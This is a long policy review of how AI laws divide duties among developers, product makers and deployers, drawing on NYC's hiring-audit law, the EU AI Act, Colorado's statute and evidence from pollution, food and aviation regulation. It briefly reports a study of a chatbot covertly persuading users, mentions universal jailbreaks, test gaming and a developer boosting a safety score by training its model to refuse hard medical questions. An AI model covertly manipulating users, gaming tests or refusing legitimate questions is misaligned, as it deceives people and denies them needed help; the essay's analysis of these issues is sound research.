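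In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had a single openly persuasive conversation on the subject. The open conversation moved support by 21 percentage points, while the covert arguments moved it by about 1 point, which could easily be chance, although a more sensitive scale showed a small effect.

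The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never encountered the subject. Its arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. The 21 points would therefore have been a very poor forecast for ordinary use. For this reason, Velez and colleagues recommend that tests of persuasion also measure how often persuasive content reaches people.

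The study's own result may not carry over to every setting either. The participants knew they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material, the issue was not prominent, and the chatbot had instructions to be discreet. A company that pushed harder might change more minds, but it would also be easier to catch. Participants rated even the discreet chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

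Fairness may depend on context more than any other property of a model does. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of speech recognition, which makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. These mistakes are a nuisance when someone is dictating a shopping list, but in a courtroom transcript they could become part of the official record and affect the verdict.

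Correcting a bias for one use can also make a model worse for another. If a developer trains a model never to produce racially discriminatory language, the model may no longer be able to help researchers look for old clauses in property deeds that barred people from owning a home because of their race. Raman and colleagues therefore don't think anyone can set a single fair outcome for a general-purpose model. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't test how often such conflicts arise.

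They conclude that the law should require more procedures. Developers would have to study how their training choices affect fairness and disclose whom they supply. Businesses that use the models would have to disclose what they use them for and test them in those uses. The breadth argument can therefore support procedural duties as well as undermine them. If nobody can specify the right outcome in advance, gathering information may be the best available start.

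### What developers choose to leave out

Some gaps in testing involve well-known social effects rather than unforeseeable uses. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models. They looked for seven such effects, including bias, unequal performance between groups, privacy and environmental costs, and scored the detail on each from 0 (no mention) to 3 (enough to understand the test). Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

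That comparison is a little unfair to developers, because the researchers found many of the outside evaluations by searching for studies of these subjects, and a paper about bias will naturally describe its bias test in detail. Changes within the same company are more informative. Meta reported bias tests in detail for several early models but only vaguely for its most recent one, and the study found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. However, the average score for bias rose again among the 11 models in the final quarter of the data.

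The researchers also interviewed ten people who work for model developers. One said that companies often run these evaluations only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies avoid reporting environmental effects because they don't want to look bad. Ten people can't represent an industry, and a company may run tests that it doesn't report. But these remarks suggest that developers leave out some tests because the results would be unwelcome, even when they know what to look for.

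Some of these tests are practical to run on the model itself. One group of tests in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) checks how models handle social relationships, including whether they avoid taking sides in disputes or encouraging people to isolate themselves. Models' pass rates for avoiding such behaviour ranged from 17% to 83%. A developer whose model scored near the bottom couldn't blame the open-ended nature of its product, because other developers' models did much better on the same questions.

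### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Defenders of testing have a good reply where harm requires a rare ability. A model that can't troubleshoot a virology experiment can't do so for a student, a terrorist or a pharmaceutical company, so testers don't have to list its users. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call such testing "upstream" safety work. It looks for abilities that would be dangerous almost anywhere, such as evading human control. Traditional engineers work "downstream", judging a self-driving car, for example, on particular roads and at particular speeds, in particular weather.

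This reply covers most of the dangers listed in SB 53, including help with biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. These are also among the largest harms, so the breadth argument is weakest where a single failure could kill the most people.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that information about pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts of making a biological weapon are getting materials and doing the laboratory work. They also argued that most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to rule out helping one.

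Later results support only part of this. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that a model can often tell dangerous biology requests from harmless ones, though not with certainty. The dangerous requests that Astra still answered may include the questions a careful terrorist would ask. Testers have also moved on from information to the laboratory skills that Narayanan and Kapoor considered more important.

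Capability tests provide the most reassurance when a model fails them. If a model can't do something dangerous even with expert prompting and good tools, the breadth of its uses adds little to that danger. If it can, the risk depends on who gets access, what safeguards they face and what else they need to cause harm, all of which vary with the setting. As models improve, they fail fewer of these tests. After OpenAI rated Astra's cyber capability Critical, it could no longer rely on a failed test for reassurance about hacking.

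Many other harms don't require a rare ability. An employer can discriminate using a model that only summarises job applications, and a model that can write a polite reminder can also write a phishing email. Capability testing is of little use against these harms because they depend on the same abilities that customers pay for.

Narayanan and Kapoor would keep adversarial testing but change its purpose. They think it should be used to warn the public about what attackers will soon be able to do, so that banks, hospitals and software companies can prepare. A test can serve this purpose without covering every use, as long as it finds the most worrying new ability early enough for others to respond.

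### Safeguards that work in many settings

A developer can also build protections into the model that apply wherever people use it. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also allows for exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to produce them in every product.

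Sexual images of adults are a more complicated case. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed non-consensual intimate images as another exception, but corrected this after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person depicted has consented. Many developers still train their models to refuse all nudes. This protects people because the public can do without AI-generated nudes much more easily than without AI-written emails. How well a general refusal works therefore depends partly on how many legitimate uses it would block.

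Good habits can also carry over. A model that reports a faulty test instead of gaming it, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments, is likely to be more useful to a bank or a laboratory. The same is true of a model that asks before deleting anything. These habits reduce accidents even in settings that nobody listed, but a developer can test them only in listed settings.

Discrimination is harder to prevent in this way. A rule against insulting language works in most products, but it won't stop a model from ranking equally good applicants differently. A rule to treat everyone identically can also be wrong. An AI assistant for doctors should take a patient's sex into account when assessing some symptoms, while one for recruiters normally shouldn't consider an applicant's sex.

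Products that rely on the same model's safeguards also share any weakness in them. A universal jailbreak may work in hundreds of products built on that model, and those without their own protections remain exposed until the developer fixes the flaw.

### Finding the rest after release

Monitoring doesn't require anyone to predict a use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to be much easier than preventing misuse inside the model, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each request alone, and may also know about an attack that has already happened. OpenAI's discovery of covert operations through status reports supports their view, at least for hosted models.

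That helps with fraud, propaganda and hacking, where a user's activity looks suspicious once an investigator has seen enough of it. Discrimination often leaves no suspicious account to investigate. An employer's request to summarise an application looks the same whether or not the summary is biased. To notice a pattern, someone has to compare thousands of results by race, sex or age, and the developer usually knows neither the applicants' characteristics nor who got the job. Incident reports can't replace that comparison because, as Raman and colleagues point out, people may not realise that a widespread harm has affected them.

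Slow changes in society are even harder to detect. In the persuasion experiment, 2,566 people completed the final survey, and a 1-point shift was still indistinguishable from chance. Detecting a shift of that size half the time would take about 18,000 people. The experiment also had a comparison group whose chatbot didn't argue with them. A developer that gives everyone the same model has no such group unless it creates one.

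If a company did try to shift opinions covertly, outsiders would have a better way to catch it than waiting for opinions to change. Velez and colleagues note that the persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Independent auditors could send the chatbot the same questions every week and check whether its answers become more political. This would detect slanted answers on the subjects the auditors chose, but it would reveal little about effects that come from how much people use the chatbot, such as losing practice at writing for themselves.

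### Leaving the setting to deployers

Hacker, Engel and Mauer prefer to place more duties on deployers and users. This makes sense for many of the harms that developers can't see, because a hospital knows its patients and an employer knows its applicants. An employer can check, for example, whether its tool rejects more women than men with similar qualifications. A deployer also has far fewer uses to test. In the earlier example, a deployer in one occupation that uses two languages and one set of tools faces 40 combinations instead of 300,000, and testing each one 300 times would take 12,000 tests.

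The reply works less well when the deployer's own product is a general assistant, because the deployer then faces much the same problem as the developer. Many people also use a model directly through the developer's app, with no other business involved, and criminals who run an open-weight model on their own computers are unlikely to assess its risks. Deployers also need information about the model that only its developer has. The AI Act's strict duties for high-risk uses would require some of these checks, but Gardhouse and colleagues report that those duties have been delayed to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

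Some harms can be seen only by looking at many deployers together. Raman and colleagues worry that one model's bias could follow a person from job applications to housing and education. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, about 1 good applicant in 3,000 is rejected by all five. If they all use the same model and it makes the same mistakes each time, the figure is 1 in 5. Each employer would see a 20% error rate in both cases, so none could detect the difference from its own records. Someone would have to know which employers use which model, which is one reason Raman and colleagues want developers to disclose whom they supply.

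They also describe schools that use AI learning tools to make up for a lack of funding. Each school may test its tool carefully and have good reasons for choosing it. Over ten years, children in poor areas could still end up being taught by software while children in rich areas have teachers, and no single school's assessment would reveal this.

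## Duties on businesses that build on and deploy the models

Legislators have tried to account for the different contexts in which models are used by dividing duties among companies. The developer describes its model, the downstream developer assesses the product it builds on the model, and the deployer monitors that product in use. Each company knows things the others don't, so the arrangement depends on what they tell one another.

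### A hiring assistant, from model to applicant

A software firm might use a general-purpose model to build a hiring assistant that summarises job applications and scores each applicant out of 100. A supermarket chain might then buy the assistant to help fill 500 jobs. The EU AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, so the model's developer, the software firm and the supermarket chain will all have duties once the high-risk rules apply.

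The developer has to give the software firm the information in Annex XII, but it doesn't have to test the model on job applications. The software firm has the heaviest duties. Under Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, it must:

- identify the risks its product poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them;
- check the data it uses for training and testing, including for bias;
- write technical documentation and make the product keep automatic logs;
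- give the supermarket instructions that cover the product's accuracy and limits;
- design the product so that a person can oversee and override it;
- make the product accurate and secure enough for its purpose.

The firm then assesses its own compliance, since the Act doesn't require an outside assessor for hiring tools. After the sale, the firm must keep collecting information about how the product performs.

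Under Article 26, the supermarket must follow the instructions, monitor the product, and have trained staff oversee it. It must also keep the logs for at least six months and tell workers and applicants that it uses the product. If it finds a serious risk, it has to stop using the product and tell the software firm and the authorities. Public bodies and some lenders and insurers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, but ordinary private employers don't have to.

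| Company | What it needs from the others | What it may never learn |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Reports of failures in real use | Who applied, and who got the job |
| Software firm | The model's error rates for different groups, warning of changes to the model, and hiring results from its customers | Evaluation results, which Annex XII doesn't list |
| Supermarket | How well the product works for its own jobs and applicants | Anything the developer didn't tell the software firm |

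A serious bias could get past the developer, the software firm and the supermarket. The model might give low scores to applicants with employment gaps, which would put many mothers at a disadvantage. The developer may have tested for insulting stereotypes, and the software firm may have tested the scores on office workers with few such gaps. The supermarket hires from the top of the list and never finds out how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job.

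Article 25 requires the software firm and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the firm needs. This could fill some of the gaps, although a start-up with ten employees may struggle to negotiate better terms than those in OpenAI's standard contract.

Oversight is also divided between regulators. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office supervises products whose makers also built the underlying model, and national authorities supervise most others. For this hiring assistant, one regulator would therefore hold the model's documentation while another investigated the product. The Commission adds that enforcement depends on member states giving their authorities adequate resources.

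### When changing a model makes a business its developer

The software firm will probably train the model a little further on past applications. This almost never makes the firm the model's developer under the Commission's one-third threshold. If the original training took 10^25 operations, the firm would need more than 3.3 × 10^24 to cross it, which is 33 times the amount at which the Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose. Further training for a hiring product might use 10^20 operations, or 0.001% of the original.

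The European Commission set the threshold high so that most firms can adapt models without having to do a developer's paperwork. But the threshold is based on computing power, which is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes. A little training on a company's past hiring decisions could teach the model to repeat that company's prejudices. The software firm would have to deal with this as the maker of a high-risk product, but nobody would have to describe the altered model to the AI Office. The threshold also comes from guidelines that don't bind the courts, so the Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

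Under a separate rule in Article 25, a business takes on the duties of a high-risk product's maker if it puts its own name on the product, substantially modifies it, or uses a general product for a high-risk purpose. If the supermarket set up an ordinary office chatbot to rank applicants, it would arguably take on all the duties in the list above, even if it had not trained a model. Many employers could take on these duties without realising it.

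### The EU's delay and the uses it leaves out

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for products in a list of sensitive areas, which according to the National Law Review includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, they start on 2 August 2028.

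The amendment didn't postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models. Until December 2027, a developer must therefore give the software firm enough information to meet the firm's legal duties, although the most important of those duties don't yet apply. Discrimination and data-protection law still apply, but neither requires the full set of checks on the product.

Even after 2027, the high-risk duties won't cover most uses of general-purpose models. They don't normally apply to customer service, marketing, software development, companionship or everyday advice. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes have had to carry labels. Someone who asks a general chatbot about chest pain will therefore know that it isn't a doctor, but no business will have had to assess how it answers such questions. People who use a model privately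 aren't deployers under the Act.

Even in the sensitive areas, a product that only does a narrow or preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk rules, unless it profiles people. The hiring assistant's scores would count as profiling, but a tool that translated applications might be exempt. The maker makes the initial decision on whether its product is exempt and records its reasons. The Commission has published draft guidelines on high-risk classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

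### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It would have required businesses to take reasonable care with high-risk AI systems and to assess their impact every year, but it never took effect. LawFuel reports that Elon Musk's xAI challenged the law in court and a federal magistrate judge stayed its enforcement. In May 2026, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law that drops both requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

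The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's case might delay it, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the January date. The law covers tools that "materially influence" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, with exemptions for many insurers and health-care providers.

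In Colorado, the software firm would have to tell the supermarket what the hiring assistant is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, what its known limitations are, and how to monitor it. The supermarket would have to tell applicants that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it would have to explain the tool's role. The applicant could then correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, where that is "commercially reasonable". Neither company would have to test for bias. The software firm would have to disclose only the limitations it knows about, so it would have less to disclose if it never looked for bias.

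Colorado's law doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions and its terms of use forbid them. The EU's early draft had a similar exemption. Colorado also exempts the maker of a component that is used in a decision tool without the maker's knowledge.

In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) proposed a way to pass information along the AI supply chain. In the draft's example, a company that builds a product on other companies' language models would have to obtain from those companies, as far as possible, the documents the law requires and pass them to its customers. But if the law doesn't apply to the model's developer, there may be no documents to obtain.

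Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a business 60 days to fix any violation that the attorney general thinks can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 40% of one employee's time. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, complained that the state had published no estimate of the costs to business. It also objected that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" wasn't binding.

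### What 391 employers posted

The best evidence on how businesses respond to such duties comes from New York City, whose Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tool every year for racial and gender bias. The employer must also post the results and tell applicants about the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

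For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in autumn 2023. They examined 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for an audit report and a notice to applicants. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes.

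| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The study doesn't show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have put the report where the students couldn't find it. It might also have emailed its notices, which the students wouldn't have seen because they didn't submit applications.

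Most importantly, the employer might have decided that the law didn't apply to its tool. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could buy the same product and have different duties because one says its recruiters give more weight to interviews. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them, and outsiders had no way to check this.

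The researchers call this "null compliance". Nobody can calculate how many employers are breaking the law without knowing which ones it covers. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the law had reduced discrimination. One employer did say it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City.

The audits that employers did post looked good. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators commonly treat anything lower as a reason to look for discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people who work in auditing said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Some also said that they had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it.

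Employers had a good financial reason not to post bad results. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so a bad result doesn't violate it, but posting one could help someone sue for discrimination. The maximum penalty for not posting is $547,500 a year if the city counts one violation a day, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller's office later audited the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency responsible for the law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025. Auditors interviewed officials, read the agency's procedures and made test calls to the city's 311 hotline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,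 NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality and auditor independence. All 32 companies had posted an audit, so the review didn't cover the much larger group that had posted none.

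*Null Compliance* says the agency lacked the power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

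That leaves a serious gap, because applicants rarely know enough to complain. They can't tell whether a tool scored them or how much weight the recruiter gave to the score.

### Who decides whether the law applies

Other legislators have drawn the line in different places.

| Law | When it covers a tool |
|---|---|
| New York City | The output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrules them |
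| California's rules, from January 2027 | The tool replaces human decision-making, completely or substantially |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | The output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The tool's intended purpose is on the high-risk list, with exceptions such as preparatory tasks |

Colorado's version deals directly with the problem in New York. The attorney general's office asked for comments on two tests of when a tool matters to a decision, one of which would have made it easier for businesses to escape the law (Byte Back, 2026). The office adopted its final rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the rules presume a score influenced a decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this, but needs evidence of what else the recruiter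 considered and whether the recruiter had the time and authority to disagree.

An employer in Colorado will therefore find it harder to claim that its recruiters ignore the scores. But the law generally excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, without producing a score, recommendation or other influential inference. The software firm could remove the score from its hiring assistant and keep the summaries. A summary that plays down an applicant's experience could do as much harm as a score, and the harm would be harder to measure.

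### How far the New York evidence carries over

The 5% figure shouldn't be applied to other laws, because it comes from employers of graduates from one university, a few months after the law took effect. The incentives behind it are more likely to recur. Some businesses will probably decide that a duty doesn't apply to them wherever the law leaves that decision to them and complying could produce evidence against them. The EU's exception for preparatory tasks lets businesses make a similar decision, though the software firm will have to record its reasons and authorities can ask to see them.

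General-purpose models also make bias audits harder. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio for a tool that scores or selects people, but not for one that writes summaries, because a summary has no selection rate. An annual audit can also go out of date quickly when the model changes. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November. New York's employers usually dealt directly with the company that had trained the model, but a hiring assistant built on a general-purpose model puts another company between them.

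The New York studies reveal little about the most severe risks, because a bias audit isn't designed to detect help with a cyberattack.

### Knowing the setting without seeing the model

The supermarket still knows its jobs and applicants far better than the developer does. It can also fix some problems without changing the model, for example by hiding the scores until a recruiter has read the application. Raman and colleagues think deployers are uniquely placed to find harms that appear only in use, and point to audits of predictive policing that led police to suspend or change their systems. They wouldn't set a minimum selection ratio for general-purpose AI as a whole, but the supermarket's context is known, so a legislator could set one there.

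The main objection is that a deployer can't inspect the model. In New York, neither employers nor their auditors typically had access to the vendor's training data or the inner workings of its software. They could still have learned a lot from the outputs. The supermarket could submit the same application under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the scores. But this would reveal only the biases it thought to test for, and it wouldn't explain them. To get a bias corrected, the supermarket would have to ask the software firm, which might have to ask the developer.

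Many deployers also have too little data to test for bias. If the hiring assistant selected 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the impact ratio would be 0.8, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time even if the tool treated both groups equally. At the same selection rates, the employer would need about 420 applicants of each sex for the gap to meet the usual standard for statistical significance.

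New York lets employers that use the same tool combine their data for an audit, provided that each contributes its own. The tool's vendor is the obvious company to organise this because it can reach all its customers and change the product if the results are bad, but it could also lose the most sales by publishing bad results.

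## Measured effects of similar duties in other industries

Researchers couldn't tell whether New York City's hiring law had reduced discrimination, and nobody seems to have measured whether the duties on general-purpose models have reduced harm. Industries such as chemicals, food and transport have had similar duties for much longer, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

### Why the effect on AI harms is hard to measure

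The laws are very new, and those in New York and Illinois haven't taken effect yet.

There is also no good comparison group. Developers normally offer the same model in Texas as in California, so Texans also get any safety benefit of California's SB 53. Comparing harm before and after a law doesn't solve this, because many developers published system cards and safety frameworks before they had to. Models have also become much more capable since, so harm could rise even if the law worked well.

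There is also no agreed count of harms. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) analyses publicly reported cases of harm from AI, including suicides and the exploitation of elderly people, and acknowledges that selection and reporting biases affect the record. Such a record will probably include a death that leads to a lawsuit but miss bad medical advice that someone followed at home. A reporting law could also raise the count by revealing incidents that companies used to keep quiet.

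Even a perfect count of the worst harms would be of little use for decades. If the yearly chance of a disaster were 1 in 100 and the duties halved it, the chance of twenty years without a disaster would rise from 82% to 90%. Twenty disaster-free years would therefore be very weak evidence that the duties had worked. More frequent incidents are only slightly easier to study. If a type of incident happened six times a year on average, a year with three or fewer would occur about 15% of the time by chance, so one such year couldn't establish that a law had halved the rate.

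*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market in which a regulator can require system cards, order an audit or impose a fine, among other options. A simulation can help compare policies, but its results depend on assumptions about how companies respond to regulators, and nobody has measured that well yet.

### Rules that make firms plan

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) analyses rules that require firms to plan how to manage a risk but let them choose their own methods. A more traditional rule might require a factory to install a particular filter or limit how much of a chemical it releases. Coglianese and Lazer argue that required planning can be effective when firms differ and regulators find it relatively hard to monitor the results. The drawback is that officials must get involved at several stages of production and judge whether a company's management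 is good, which is often unclear.

General-purpose models fit this description fairly well, especially because results are hard to monitor. That also makes it hard to find out whether the planning works, so the best studies come from industries where researchers could track a measurable outcome.

The closest precedent for a safety framework may be the rules on toxic chemicals that 14 US states adopted in the 1990s. Each factory had to review its production processes and develop its own goals and procedures for reducing risk. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used data on just over 31,000 factories to compare those under such rules with the rest. Those under the rules reduced their total releases of toxic chemicals by more and were more likely to cut pollution at its source.

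That is encouraging, because the states didn't dictate the method or the result. However, the states weren't chosen at random, and those that adopted the rules may also have been putting other pressure on factories. The total also counts a pound of a mild chemical the same as a pound of a very dangerous one.

The factories reported their own releases, too. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also found significant effects from pollution-prevention programmes, but it notes that when regulators get better at monitoring, reported releases can go up or down, depending on whether officials can verify the reports. A fall in reported pollution is therefore more convincing if someone has checked the reports.

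Factories also had their own financial reason to cooperate, because they pay for their chemicals and a review that finds a leak may save them money. An AI developer has less to gain from stopping a customer who uses its model to defraud strangers, although bad publicity gives it some reason to try.

Hazard-control rules require food plants to plan in a similar way. A plant lists the points where food could become contaminated, sets a limit for each (such as a minimum cooking temperature), checks that it stays within the limit and records how it responds to any breach. The United States introduced such rules for seafood, meat, poultry and juice between 1995 and 2001. The rule for meat and poultry also limited how often samples could test positive for salmonella, so any later fall in contamination can't be credited to planning alone. Enforcement was a weakness. Congress's auditors concluded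 in 2001 that federal oversight of seafood didn't sufficiently protect consumers, and in 2002 they called for better enforcement of the meat and poultry rules.

Food manufacturers can set a heating limit they know will work because scientists have established how much heat kills salmonella, but AI developers have no equivalent figure for most of the behaviour they worry about.

### Disclosure and the restaurant grades

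The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure". They argue that people receive far more disclosures than they can read and often lack the knowledge to use the ones they do read, as when a patient signs a ten-page consent form.

For years, the main counterexample was the letter grades for hygiene that Los Angeles County began issuing in January 1998 for restaurants to display. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores had improved, customers had responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once called the grades an effective "emblem of simplification". Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grading, and officials or commentators cited the illness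 finding in 61% of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*.

Ho and colleagues were designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county. They found that the trial would probably fail to detect even a 20% cut in hospital admissions, because admissions varied so much by chance. To find out why Los Angeles had produced such a clear result, they extended the original five years of hospital data to 26 years.

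The longer record suggested another explanation. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history hit Southern California before the grades began, and admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. When the researchers applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, they found almost the same apparent effect, although none of those counties had changed its restaurant grading. The effect in Los Angeles disappeared when they corrected the comparison.

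In a reply defending their result, Jin and Leslie (2019) still found a decline compared with California as a whole, but it was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, since restaurant chains operate across county lines. But a regional outbreak that was ending anyway would produce the same pattern, so the effect on illness is unproven.

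Ho and colleagues explain that a few outbreaks cause the vast majority of hospital admissions. In a short study, the end of one outbreak can easily look like the effect of a law, and methods that avoid this error usually can't detect even a large effect. Harm from general-purpose models may be at least as uneven, since one flaw in a model can affect every product built on it.

Ho and colleagues didn't dispute the other two findings, on inspection scores and customers. Disclosure may therefore have changed what restaurants did without measurably reducing illness. Similarly, the transparency index led AI companies to publish more, but nobody knows whether this has made anyone safer.

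Disclosure can even do harm. Ho and colleagues cite a study that concluded report cards for heart surgery had made society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients. A hospital can lower its death rate by turning away the sickest people. Similarly, a developer could improve a published safety score by training its model to refuse difficult medical questions, including those from people who need an answer.

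### Changing who pays the auditor

The strongest evidence that a procedural duty can reduce harm comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measures pollution on three visits and reports the readings to the state regulator.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied a system that worked badly, in which factories chose and paid their own auditors. Before running their experiment, the researchers heard that a factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Auditors often charged less than it cost to take the readings, so some were presumably making them up. The regulator hardly used the reports because it didn't trust them. Factory owners then sued to abolish the audits because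 the regulator wasn't following them up, but they lost.

The researchers and the regulator spent two years testing an alternative. They took all 473 eligible factories in two regions and randomly placed half of them under a new system with four changes:

- each factory had to use an auditor assigned to it at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit;
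- a technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings;
- from the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut that share by 80%, to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

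About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution hardly changed. For one common measure of water pollution, the amount of oxygen that bacteria use to break down the waste, a drop of that size would be about 61 milligrams per litre, or twice the legal limit.

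The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.41, and a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group make the effect look larger. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They tested the four changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accurate auditors began to earn more, which suggests that pay made a difference.

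The proportion of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, probably because they faced the greatest threat of penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off services such as electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

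The experiment compared two kinds of audit, so it can't show that any audit is better than none. The audits in Gujarat also enforced a legal limit on how much each factory could pollute. An honest auditor of an AI developer might have no such limit to compare the results with, and the developer would usually choose and hire the auditor.

### Reporting near misses in aviation

A crash in December 1974 taught airlines the value of sharing reports of near misses. An airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached the crew that crashed.

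The United States set up a confidential aviation reporting system in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. NASA removes names from the reports and shares the lessons so that airlines can learn from each other's mistakes.

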